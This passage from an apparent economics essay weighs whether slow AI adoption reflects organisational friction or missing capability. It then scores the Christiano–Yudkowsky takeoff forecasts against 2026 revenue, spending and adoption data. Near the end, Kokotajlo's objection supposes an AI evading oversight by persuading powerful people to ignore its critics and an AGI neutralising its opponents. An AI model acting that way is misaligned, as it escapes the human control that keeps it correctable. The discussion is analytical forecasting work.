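The answer can also refer to missing capability. A roofer may say that AI doesn't apply to roofing because no affordable machine can carry tiles up a ladder and lay them. The firm has plenty of work for such a machine, so the obstacle is what AI can't yet do. Physical work is common among small firms, which may explain many of the answers in construction, transport and food service.

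An experiment could measure how often non-users say AI does not apply to their business because they do not know what it could do for them. Researchers would show a random half of non-users a short list of tasks for which similar firms use AI, then ask all of them whether AI applied to their business. If 60 percent of those who had not seen the list said no, compared with 40 percent of those who had, lack of knowledge would explain about a third of the no answers in the first group. Some respondents might say yes to please the interviewer, so the researchers would also need to check later whether they had started using AI.

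### Complementary investment and the J-curve

Suppose an insurer buys a model that drafts good letters to claimants. The claims records are in a 20-year-old database, so programmers must first connect the model to it. The legal and security departments must approve sending customers' data to the supplier, managers must decide who checks each letter, and clerks must learn to spot the model's errors. Even then, the insurer saves little until it gives the clerks other work or employs fewer of them.

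These are complementary investments, meaning spending on other things a technology needs before it becomes profitable. Some require trial and error. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) points out that firms and innovators typically have to experiment before a new technology fits into production. Nobody can tell the insurer in advance which letters need a human check, and a rival's answer may not suit the insurer's customers.

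In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how such investments distort productivity statistics. New procedures, cleaned data and trained staff are intangible capital, which helps a firm produce more later. National accounts count the labour that goes into creating this capital as an input, but mostly don't count the capital as output when the firm creates it.

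Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For two years, the firm moves six of them from production to preparing for AI, and output falls to 94 units a year. Measured productivity therefore falls by 6 percent, even though the six employees are producing something valuable. In the third year, all 100 return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 17 percent, which overstates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on the earlier, uncounted work. Plotted over time, the fall and rise look roughly like a J.

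Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investments connected with computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 about 15.9 percent above the official level. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined.

The J-curve predicts that firms on the downward part of the curve are spending money or staff time on preparation. We can check this prediction, which matters because the J-curve is otherwise an easy excuse for any disappointing result. In the first BTOS supplement, 50.5 percent of AI-using firms had made no changes in order to use AI. About a fifth had trained existing staff, a similar share had developed new workflows, 8.0 percent had changed how they collected or managed data, and 7.8 percent had used outside firms to install AI.

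So half of the users weren't on a J-curve, because they had made no investments that could produce gains later. Their lack of results must have another explanation, such as light use of a chatbot for unimportant work. Firms that expected to use AI in the following six months had more ambitious plans, with 41.9 percent intending to train staff and 37.6 percent to develop new workflows. Yet two years later, most AI users in North Carolina had still made no operational changes. The J-curve can explain delayed gains at the minority of firms that are reorganising, but so far it explains little about the rest.

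### When one step blocks the rest

Even a willing firm with a capable model may get little from automating one piece of a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps that a person does by hand, does with AI's help, or leaves entirely to AI. When AI carries out several consecutive steps, which the paper calls an AI chain, a person needs to check only the last result.

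Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps as one chain, the data scientist checks only the report, not the data and the analysis too. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking, but it gives the AI one more chance to fail.

Suppose a job has three steps that each take 30 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its output takes 28 minutes, whether it does one step or all three. If the AI gets each step right with probability q, and the worker starts over after a failure, a single step takes 28/q minutes on average and a chain of all three takes 28/q³.

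| Success rate per step | One step with AI | Three steps as a chain | Three steps by hand | Cheapest way to do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 min | 224 min | 90 min | By hand |
| 65% | 43 min | 102 min | 90 min | By hand |
| 70% | 40 min | 82 min | 90 min | AI for all three steps |
| 90% | 31 min | 38 min | 90 min | AI for all three steps |

The firm has no reason to change anything when the success rate rises from 50 to 65 percent, but when it rises further to 70 percent, the firm should switch from using no AI to using it for every step. An observer who saw no response to the first improvement might blame organisational friction, although the example contains none. Demirer and colleagues likewise conclude that small improvements may have little effect until they make a different arrangement of the work cheaper, and that firms may then reorganise abruptly.

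Now suppose that a person must still do the middle step. At a success rate of 90 percent, using AI for the first or last step takes 31 minutes, a minute longer than doing it by hand. The worker therefore does all three steps by hand, and a job that could take 38 minutes takes 90. The obstacle at the middle step keeps the worker from using AI for the other two, even though AI can do them well.

That obstacle could be friction, if the middle step requires data from an old system that the AI has no permission to read, or missing capability, if the step requires a judgement that the AI gets wrong. The firm's AI use would be zero in both cases, so to tell them apart we would have to know why a person still does the middle step.

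Demirer and colleagues also tested their model's predictions. They combined official descriptions of each occupation's tasks, human ratings of which tasks AI could help with, records of how people use Anthropic's AI, and a likely order of tasks that a GPT model generated for each occupation. The tasks that AI carried out tended to be next to one another. Among occupations with the same share of tasks suited to AI, people used AI for a smaller share of tasks where the suitable ones were more scattered through the workflow.

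The result most relevant to friction is that, when similar steps appeared in different occupations, people were more likely to use AI for the step in occupations where AI also did the neighbouring steps. A model's ability at a step therefore can't fully explain where people use AI. The surrounding work also matters, and a firm may be able to rearrange that work if it has time.

The evidence has weak points. A language model guessed the order of the steps, and real offices may follow a different one. The usage records also come from only one supplier. Someone who already has a chatbot open for one step may use it for the next out of convenience, which would produce the same pattern even if chaining steps saved no checking.

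The model also implies that jobs change sooner when the steps AI can do come one after another. Preparing a lecture involves background research, slides and examples, all of which AI can do in one block before a teacher checks the result. A tutor switches between similar activities and conversation with a student, so the steps AI can do are scattered. The lecturer would therefore get more out of AI than the tutor, even if both had the same AI model and it could do the same share of their work.

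### Patel's case that slow diffusion means missing capability

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in two 2025 essays that people blame slow diffusion for what is really a lack of ability in the models. If models were as capable as human workers, he reasoned, companies would integrate them faster than they do new employees. An AI worker could read a company's internal messages and documents within minutes and pick up the skills of the AI workers already there. It would also be less risky to hire, because every copy of a tested model would be equally good, while an employer can't be sure beforehand how good a person is. Companies hire people all the time despite that risk, so they should be even more eager to take on AI workers.

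Patel thought the crucial missing ability was learning on the job. He had spent many hours getting models to help with tasks such as editing transcripts, and found that they were often decent at first but didn't improve with feedback as a human assistant would. A new employee is useful after six months mainly because of what they have learned about the firm. He thought the main reason large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI was that it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of it, not that their managers were stodgy.

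The argument is strong against the claim that AI already matches human workers and only bureaucracy hides this. Employers have established procedures for bringing in human labour, and AI that was truly equivalent to a human worker could be brought in through many of them. Some evidence on early users also fits missing capability. In the BTOS data for September 2023 to February 2024, 14.5 percent of firms that were using AI did not expect to use it in the next six months, and another 17.6 percent didn't know whether they would. The firms that planned to stop had already overcome whatever delayed their first use, so either the tools had disappointed them or they had no further need for AI.

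Patel's conclusion rules out AI that equals a human worker in every relevant way, but it doesn't rule out friction for the less capable AI that firms can buy. A hospital could still take two years to approve a model that transcribes perfectly but can do nothing else.

His comparison with hiring also fails where the law or a contract requires a responsible person. Engineers need a licence to sign off a bridge design, and pharmacists need one to dispense a drug, so an equally skilled AI without a licence couldn't take either job, however quickly it had read the employer's files. This objection has little force for work that needs no licence, such as market research or internal software.

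AI companies argue instead that customers use only part of what existing models can do. OpenAI calls this gap a "capability overhang". In a February 2026 interview on Patel's podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that a start-up's programmers may begin using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, many months before those at a large enterprise. The large company must first put the product through legal review and security checks, and get senior managers to approve the spending. In his account, AI spreads faster than earlier technologies, but not instantly.

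Amodei's example is useful because it holds the model constant, but he was describing his own company's customers and gave no systematic data. AI companies also profit when disappointed customers believe they should reorganise and buy more. The companies have records that could support this claim, showing which features each customer has and which it uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor reported very low use of ChatGPT's thinking models, which is some independent evidence of an overhang. Legal departments weren't stopping most people from using these models. Some people didn't know what the better models were for, which is a kind of friction, but others were asking for recipes and didn't need a better model.

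Both sides may be right about the same firm. Suppose a tool would save a company $30,000 a year in staff time, but finding and correcting its mistakes would cost $20,000 a year and connecting it to old software would cost $40,000 once. The net saving of $10,000 a year would take four years to cover the connection cost, and the company requires payback within two. If a better model halved the cost of mistakes, the net saving would rise to $20,000 a year and the tool would pay back in two years. Halving the connection cost instead would also bring the payback time down to two years. Either change would lead the company to adopt the tool, so Patel could blame the model and Amodei could blame the old software.

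We therefore shouldn't expect to divide low adoption neatly into percentages due to friction and capability. It is more useful to ask how much AI use would change if only the model improved, and how much if only the firm did.

### Comparing firms that have the same model

Almost any American firm can buy the leading models, so differences in adoption between firms can't come only from what the models can do in general, but they can come from differences in the firms' work. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, only about 17 percent of retailers expected in May 2026 to be using AI within six months, less than half the rate the information sector had already reached. A language model can do less work for a shop than for a publisher, so need and capability could produce this gap without any friction.

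A fairer test compares firms in the same industry that find it easier or harder to change. Young firms have less old software and fewer settled procedures to change. Census surveys from before ChatGPT found that younger firms were more likely to use AI than older firms of similar size in the same industry, as we would expect if friction slows adoption. In the BTOS between September 2023 and February 2024, 7.1 percent of firms up to five years old used AI, compared with 2.8 percent of the oldest group, though these figures are not adjusted for size or industry.

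But when each firm counts in proportion to its employees, the rates are 6.3 percent for the youngest group and 5.5 percent for the oldest. Large old firms must therefore have used AI much more than small old ones, even though they presumably had the most old software and the longest approval procedures. They may have had more work for AI and more specialists to install it, which could have made up for the friction. Small old firms may include many owners near retirement who see no point in learning a new tool.

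The Danish surveys by Humlum and Vestergaard come closer to holding the work constant, because they cover only 11 occupations. The share of workers who had used a chatbot for work was more than twice as high where employers promoted chatbots as where they did nothing. Both groups had access to broadly the same technology, which suggests that employers strongly influence use. However, employers with many willing users were probably also more likely to promote chatbots.

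More use does not prove that friction had been preventing profitable use. The Danish workers who used chatbots gained nothing measurable in pay or hours, even at workplaces that encouraged them. If the extra use brought the employers little, employers without such programmes weren't missing much. To show friction in the strict sense, a study would have to find that removing an obstacle raised both use and profit. Ideally, one company would remove the obstacle at randomly chosen branches first.

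### Watching what happens after a major release

A major release changes what AI can do on a known date, while most firms' procedures stay the same for the next few months. A quick rise in use would therefore suggest that missing capability had been the obstacle. If use did not rise, the reason could be friction or lack of need, but it could also be that AI was still not capable enough to be worth using across a chain of linked tasks.

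The release of ChatGPT is the clearest case, because chatbots seem to have ended the long plateau in firms' use of AI. A change in the technology removed much of the friction that earlier AI involved, even though the new users were no better organised than before. This supports Patel's emphasis on the product, but it also shows that the friction was real for earlier products.

Later releases seem to have raised spending by existing customers more than they sped up adoption by new ones. A firm with a subscription can respond to a better model by using it more, but a firm without one must first decide to start. We would expect this pattern if starting involves more friction than expanding, but a lack of need among the remaining non-users would also explain it.

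Paying customers can also adopt a new supplier quickly, as Anthropic's gains among Ramp's customers showed. Purchasing procedures evidently didn't stop these companies from buying a product they wanted. But Ramp's customers are unusually keen on AI, and a new subscription for a few programmers is much easier to approve than a system that handles insurance claims.

A more decisive study would follow companies whose supplier upgrades their AI model automatically, without a new contract or security review. It would measure use before and after the upgrade, comparing tasks the new model does much better with tasks it does hardly any better. If use rose only for the much-improved tasks, the old model's lack of capability had been the obstacle. The records behind *How Organizations Use AI*, which cover OpenAI's business customers, seem well suited to this if researchers can classify the tasks without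 exposing customers' data.

### Comparing work with few and many approvals

If approvals are the obstacle, AI should spread first where one person can decide to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives delays that fit this prediction, generally shorter for coding assistants than for medical systems. The medical delay is among the better evidence for friction because it begins after the system has matched doctors' accuracy in research settings.

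Even there, some of the delay may be due to missing capability. A system that matches doctors on tidy research images may do worse with a clinic's older scanner or with patients who have several illnesses at once, and testing before approval is meant to find such failures. Friction as defined here excludes the time spent discovering that a product doesn't work, but includes time spent waiting for a committee to meet after the tests have succeeded.

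Work that needs many approvals also tends to be work in which mistakes do serious harm. A programmer can run code, see that it fails and try again, but a doctor can't handle a wrong diagnosis that way. A model with the same error rate in both jobs could be good enough for the programmer and not for the doctor. Whether rules or unreliability slows AI adoption more in such work is still disputed.

Comparisons within one company avoid some of these problems. A bank could use the same model to summarise internal meetings, which requires little approval, and loan files, which requires much more. If staff found both kinds of summary equally accurate and errors in them equally serious, a long delay for the loan files would be strong evidence of friction. The bank could measure that delay by recording when the model first met its accuracy standard and when loan officers began using it routinely.

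## Scoring the forecasts against the evidence

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one forecast is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Multiplying someone's earlier odds on the two forecasts by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after the observation, so a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

The ratios here have the gradualist forecast on top, so a number above 1 favours Christiano and a number below 1 favours Yudkowsky.

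### The level of adoption

In the autumn of 2026, 25 percent of American firms reported using AI. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave a probability for such a figure in their 2021 exchange, so the percentages in this table are illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if the gradualist forecast is right | Probability if the friction forecast is right | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the gradualist is right, starting from 50% |
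|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30% of firms use AI four years after ChatGPT | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 46% |
| A later AI capability spreads through the same industries in half the time or less | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 80% |
| It doesn't | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 32% |

Someone who was undecided between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views before learning the adoption rate should still be undecided afterwards. The likelihood ratio could be far from 1 only if one of them had practically ruled out a rate of about a quarter, and neither did. Christiano expected early systems to be slow to deploy. Yudkowsky said he could perhaps see neural networks being as ubiquitous by 2035 as computers were in 1995 or 2005, though he didn't think that would fulfil Christiano's forecast.

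American workers are already close to the lower end of that range. In May 2026, 45 percent of them used generative AI for their jobs. Computer use at work passed that level in 1993. Firms are further behind, but if adoption continues at its present logistic rate, about 90 percent of them would use AI by 2033. That would still fit what Yudkowsky said, so the headline rate can rise a long way without counting against the friction forecast.

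Christiano told Yudkowsky that he predicted "much wider adoption than you". He attached no number or date to this, so nobody can score it.

The forecasts disagree about whether the lag shrinks, which is why the second and third rows have ratios further from 1. But nobody seems to have measured the lag for two generations of AI in the same industries, so we don't know which of those rows describes what happened.

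### Speed and depth

The speed of adoption is weak evidence against Christiano's forecast. If the deployment lag were shrinking, adoption should have accelerated, but the logistic growth rate among American firms stayed at about 0.5 a year as models improved. The firms that haven't yet adopted AI probably have less use for it, which could mask a shrinking lag, so the likelihood ratio is only slightly below 1.

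The faster uptake among workers seems to fit Christiano's forecast better. But an employee who uses a private chatbot account has bypassed the bureaucracy on a small scale, which is how Yudkowsky expected technology to succeed.

The evidence on how deeply firms use AI favours Yudkowsky more clearly. About half of AI-using firms reported in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had no effect on tasks, and most executives had noticed no change in productivity. Such shallow use was more likely under the friction forecast and the normal-technology view than under Christiano's forecast, though a gradualist can call it the slow beginning that Christiano predicted.

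Those surveys are somewhat old, though. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) reports that spending is growing faster than the number of paying organisations, as companies move from buying access for employees to paying for work that agents do. Most of that growth came after the winter surveys on depth of adoption. If agents now do much more of the work at existing customers, those surveys would have missed it, as would a count of firms.

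### The prediction about coding assistants

The most precise prediction in the 2021 exchange concerned Codex, then a new OpenAI model that wrote code on request. Christiano thought it was still not useful, while Yudkowsky hadn't tried it but thought it was a surprisingly high starting point.

Christiano expected Codex's value to be modest compared with the cost of research and development. He guessed that it would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. The next table starts his forecast at the full $10 million in 2021, which favors him because actual spending was higher.

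| Year | Christiano's path | Estimated spending on AI coding tools | Spending as a multiple of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10 million | | |
| 2024 | $80 million | about $0.6 billion | 7 |
| 2025 | $160 million | about $4 billion | 25 |
| 2026 | $320 million | $34 billion | 106 |

The spending estimates come from Menlo Ventures. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* gives Menlo's 2025 figure and the sevenfold growth from 2024, which together imply the 2024 figure. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, gives the 2026 figure. Christiano's path wouldn't reach $34 billion until 2033.

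The comparison isn't exact. The 2026 estimate is annualised, so it scales recent spending up to a full year, which in a fast-growing market overstates what customers spend in the calendar year. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which sells the leading coding tool. But even half the estimate would be more than 50 times the value on Christiano's path. Willison (2026) also quotes Anthropic's February announcement that Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year, nearly eight times the path's value for 2026.

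Christiano was also talking about the value of one product rather than its sales. Reading "value" strictly makes the forecast's error larger, since customers presumably get more from a tool than they pay for it. Yudkowsky had already noted that competition could keep suppliers' earnings far below the value they produced.

The number was far too low. A gradualist's underestimate of AI's commercial success doesn't vindicate someone who expected bureaucracy to limit that success, but it does count against Christiano's picture of a modest product improving at a comfortable pace. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. That range included what happened, but also nearly every other outcome.

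### Whether the income jumped

Yudkowsky and Christiano nearly bet on how income from Codex would grow. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano would win if it followed a smooth exponential and that he himself would win if it looked "jumpier". He asked how they could quantify this, but they never settled it.

Spending on coding tools grew steadily across the market but jumped for individual products. Total spending grew about sevenfold in 2025 and 7.7-fold in 2026, a nearly constant exponential rate that was much faster than doubling each year. But Rojas reports that the combined total for Claude Code and OpenAI's current Codex product rose from about $1 billion to $24 billion in one year. Independent coding companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, grew 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion.

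Anthropic's total revenue falls in between. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the company's annual run rate (recent revenue scaled to a year) as $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion that December and $9 billion at the end of 2025. It was $14 billion in February 2026, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and over $47 billion by late May. The largest of these monthly increases in 2026 was 58 percent, from March to April.

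Christiano argued that Yudkowsky's view implied products worth $100 billion a year appearing out of nowhere. Anthropic's revenue is approaching that size, but it grew gradually over almost three years, which fits Christiano's view better. Still, the steady growth in total revenue may partly reflect buyers moving from one product to another. Christiano allowed for this when he warned that slow adoption by programmers could smooth out jumps in ability.

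### Concentration in programming

Yudkowsky deserves credit for naming coding as a lightly regulated field where income might jump. Menlo estimates that coding accounts for 44 percent of spending on AI applications in 2026 ($34.0 billion of $77.3 billion), up from about 23 percent a year earlier. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers pay, on average, less than $75 a month for each user of Anthropic's enterprise product who doesn't code, which is the price of an ordinary software subscription.

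But spending elsewhere also rose quickly, tripling to $25 billion for company chatbots. Subtracting chatbots and the exceptional field from the total leaves about $18 billion for every other application, up from about $6 billion in 2025. Both increases fit at least the escalation in Christiano's prediction of "gradually escalating value of AI in lots of different industries".

The success of coding doesn't establish Yudkowsky's explanation either. Code is easier to test than a diagnosis, which would explain why coding came first just as well as light regulation does. Christiano also expected coding tools to speed up programming substantially before AGI, so the prominence of coding by itself gives a ratio only slightly below 1.

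### Revenue, investment and world output

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue at about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) has since given a higher figure for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) warns that the two companies may calculate run rates differently, so the sum is approximate.

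Anthropic's growth has since slowed sharply. Fortune reported that its revenue rose by more than 140 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.73 billion to about $11.5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the third-quarter figure at $16.8 billion, a rise of 45 percent. He calls this disappointing and partly blames rivals' better models. Growth of 45 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

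In 2021, Yudkowsky said that the main way AI investment could rise rapidly was if AI earned huge profits without bureaucracy effectively prohibiting it. Christiano then said that AI could "pretty seamlessly" reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue if companies redirected their existing research budgets. That now looks likely.

Investment has risen greatly. Dubach reports in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* that by May 2026 the largest cloud companies planned almost $690 billion of capital spending for the year. They are spending well ahead of AI revenue, which fits Christiano's forecast that such investment would be made largely in hopes of future profit. This is moderate evidence for his view, because rules and approvals evidently haven't stopped investors from expecting large returns. The evidence would be stronger if those returns had already arrived.

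AI has not yet reached two larger thresholds from the exchange. Christiano imagined trillions of dollars going into AI research and hardware, with revenue probably in the trillions too, and Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. If AI revenue reaches trillions of dollars before AGI arrives, Yudkowsky's friction forecast will have failed by his own standard.

Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper article on Menlo's latest estimates, puts spending on model development at an annualised $102.5 billion. Christiano's rough figure for AI research in 2021 was $10 billion a year. A tenfold rise over five years is fast, but it isn't the jump he described.

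The same article supports Christiano's expectation that AI would be worth a modest multiple of its research costs. Companies spend about $1.70 on using AI for every dollar spent on developing models. He said he would be surprised if AI's value far exceeded the cost of research, though not if it were ten times the cost in an example someone had chosen for its success.

World output has not grown by 10 percent in any year since the exchange. Christiano thought such a year was very likely to come before the end of the world, though perhaps too late to be a helpful test. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. If it happened clearly because AI had become ubiquitous, he would be fairly comfortable accepting it as the start of what Christiano had forecast.

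Christiano described a scenario in which Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky replied with his often-quoted expectation that "bureaucratic obstacles" would keep much GDP from resulting, but then conceded that the spending itself could raise world output by hundreds of billions. The investment boom can therefore add to GDP without being evidence that AI has made other companies more productive.

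AI is also still too small a part of total output for output data to help much in choosing between the forecasts. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), its annual report on companies' use of AI, puts spending on deployment at $177 billion a year, which is less than 0.2 percent of world output of over $100 trillion. Even if the buyers gained twice what they paid, the effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth, and both forecasts predict that it would not be visible yet.

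Menlo's annualised series for AI spending rises from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $8.5 billion in 2024, $33 billion in 2025 and $177 billion in September 2026 (the middle two figures are below the totals in its earlier report). Another three years at the latest pace would take spending past $20 trillion, around a fifth of today's world output. Growth will almost certainly slow before then. Yudkowsky will have been right about the mechanism if it slows because buyers outside programming can't get AI through their own procedures, but not if spending reaches several trillion dollars first.

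### The case for each forecast

A gradualist can point out that AI became a large business before AGI, with revenue passing through the millions and then the billions. Christiano's largest numerical error was an underestimate. People who stress deployment friction can reply that AI revenue is still a small part of the economy after a hundredfold rise from almost nothing, and that it may replace other spending on software or contractors. Both points are fair, but the rise has been too broad for programming to explain all of it.

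Yudkowsky's friction forecast does well because he named programmers as an exception in advance. Programmers bought AI heavily, while most firms in other fields still report light use or none after several generations of better models. Gradualists can answer that much of the shortfall reflects missing capability or lack of need rather than friction. High adoption in finance is also a problem for Yudkowsky's forecast, though the available surveys can't show whether banks use AI for anything consequential.

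The best evidence for the normal-technology view is that the pace of adoption changed little when the models improved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model removes only one of several limits, so we would expect existing customers to spend more while other firms keep joining at the old rate. Their denial that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed is weaker. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that sales to eager customers aren't the same as diffusion through the economy, and four years is too short to refute their main claim, which is about effects over decades.

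The ratio between their view and Yudkowsky's stays near 1 throughout, because the two make almost the same predictions for the years before AGI.

### Hindsight, vague terms and double counting

Readers of the 2021 exchange will now notice Yudkowsky's remark about coding because coding took off. In the same sentence he named artificial companions, which he elsewhere imagined as a hundred-billion-dollar industry in ten years. That prediction remains open until 2031, but a fair score has to include it. It would have been better to choose which statements to score before checking the results, but that is no longer possible.

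Vague forecasts are also hard to score. A forecaster who says that income "could be anything" gives some probability to every outcome and so never fails badly. Christiano named a figure and was wrong. That should count against him, but counting only misses would reward people for never giving numbers. The score should instead reflect how much probability each forecaster gave to what happened, though neither gave enough detail to calculate this.

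Estimates of AI spending also depend on definitions. Dubach lists estimates of the 2025 AI market that range from $37 billion, for generative AI in American companies, to $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide. The largest is about forty times the smallest, so someone could pick a figure to suit either forecast. Dubach treats Menlo's 2025 total as American, while the Chinese article describes the newer series as global.

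Multiplying separate ratios for adoption, spending, revenue and investment would also be a mistake, because multiplication works only if each observation adds information that the others don't contain. One company's purchase of Claude Code raises Anthropic's revenue, Menlo's spending estimate and perhaps the adoption rate. Four ratios of 2 would multiply to 16, but if all four came from the same purchases, the right answer would be closer to 2.

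Finally, early evidence could refute the friction forecast but could hardly confirm it. Christiano observed that a bet on 10 percent growth could not pay out for Yudkowsky until the world ended. Every year without such growth is compatible with both forecasts, whereas a single year of it could decide the matter in Christiano's favor. Anyone scoring the forecasts in 2026 therefore can't treat the lack of a decisive result as a draw.

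### Kokotajlo's objection to measuring takeoff by GDP

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that world GDP is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come years before or after output accelerates. His objection extends to adoption rates, because firms' use of AI also lags what AI can do.

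He sees no general reason why the AI abilities that speed up the economy should be the same ones that bring about the point of no return, or why the two effects should follow after the same delay. Speeding up the world economy may require new products, tests and factories. An AI trying to keep its freedom might only have to persuade powerful people to ignore its critics, which could be much quicker. Governments or companies could also keep their best systems off the market, so those systems would add nothing to sales.

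Kokotajlo gives two examples in which GDP would mislead, one in each direction. In the first, deployment takes years, so output growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent. People still have plenty of warning, because profitable weaker systems and visible research progress alarmed everyone beforehand. In the second, the first AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It neutralises its opponents quickly, but its cost and restrictions on it keep it from transforming the economy at once, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's criterion the first takeoff is fast and the second is slow, although the first gives people more chance to prepare.

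He would rather judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. These include whether smaller failures give warning, how worried people are, how varied the leading AIs are, how many projects share the lead and how strange the world has become. Business surveys don't cover any of these, and all are harder to measure than GDP.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and much of the world's sea trade by 1700, but growth in world output only picked up strongly around 1850. Christiano objected that growth in the leading countries was already unusual. Britain's population grew by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14 percent a year over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this made the example weaker support for his case.

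In conversation with Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did. People can therefore put a system to work in the months or years before a substantially better one replaces it. Claude Code partly supports this view, since it reached a $2.5 billion run rate nine months after its public release. But programmers could adopt it without building a factory or waiting for a regulator, and Kokotajlo's longest delays come from work that requires such steps. Whether Christiano is right therefore depends on how quickly AI spreads outside software, which present adoption data measure badly.

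Christiano has since become less sure of his GDP criterion, for a reason unrelated to friction. Suppose AI can fully replace human labour, so total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI's output will have grown from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent. With a little growth in human output, total output will have doubled over those four years, as the gradualist forecast requires.

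If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people do. Total output will have grown by about 50 percent over the previous four years, plus any growth in people's output, so the criterion will probably fail. Christiano thinks AI and people will partly complement each other, which would slow the process. But he raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this definition from 30 percent to 40–50 percent.

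The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's share of output, and such growth may not last. If it did, it would refute Yudkowsky's expectation that institutions would keep the economic effect of earlier AI small. But growth that fast could also lead to a one-year doubling of the economy before the four-year doubling that Christiano expects to come first.
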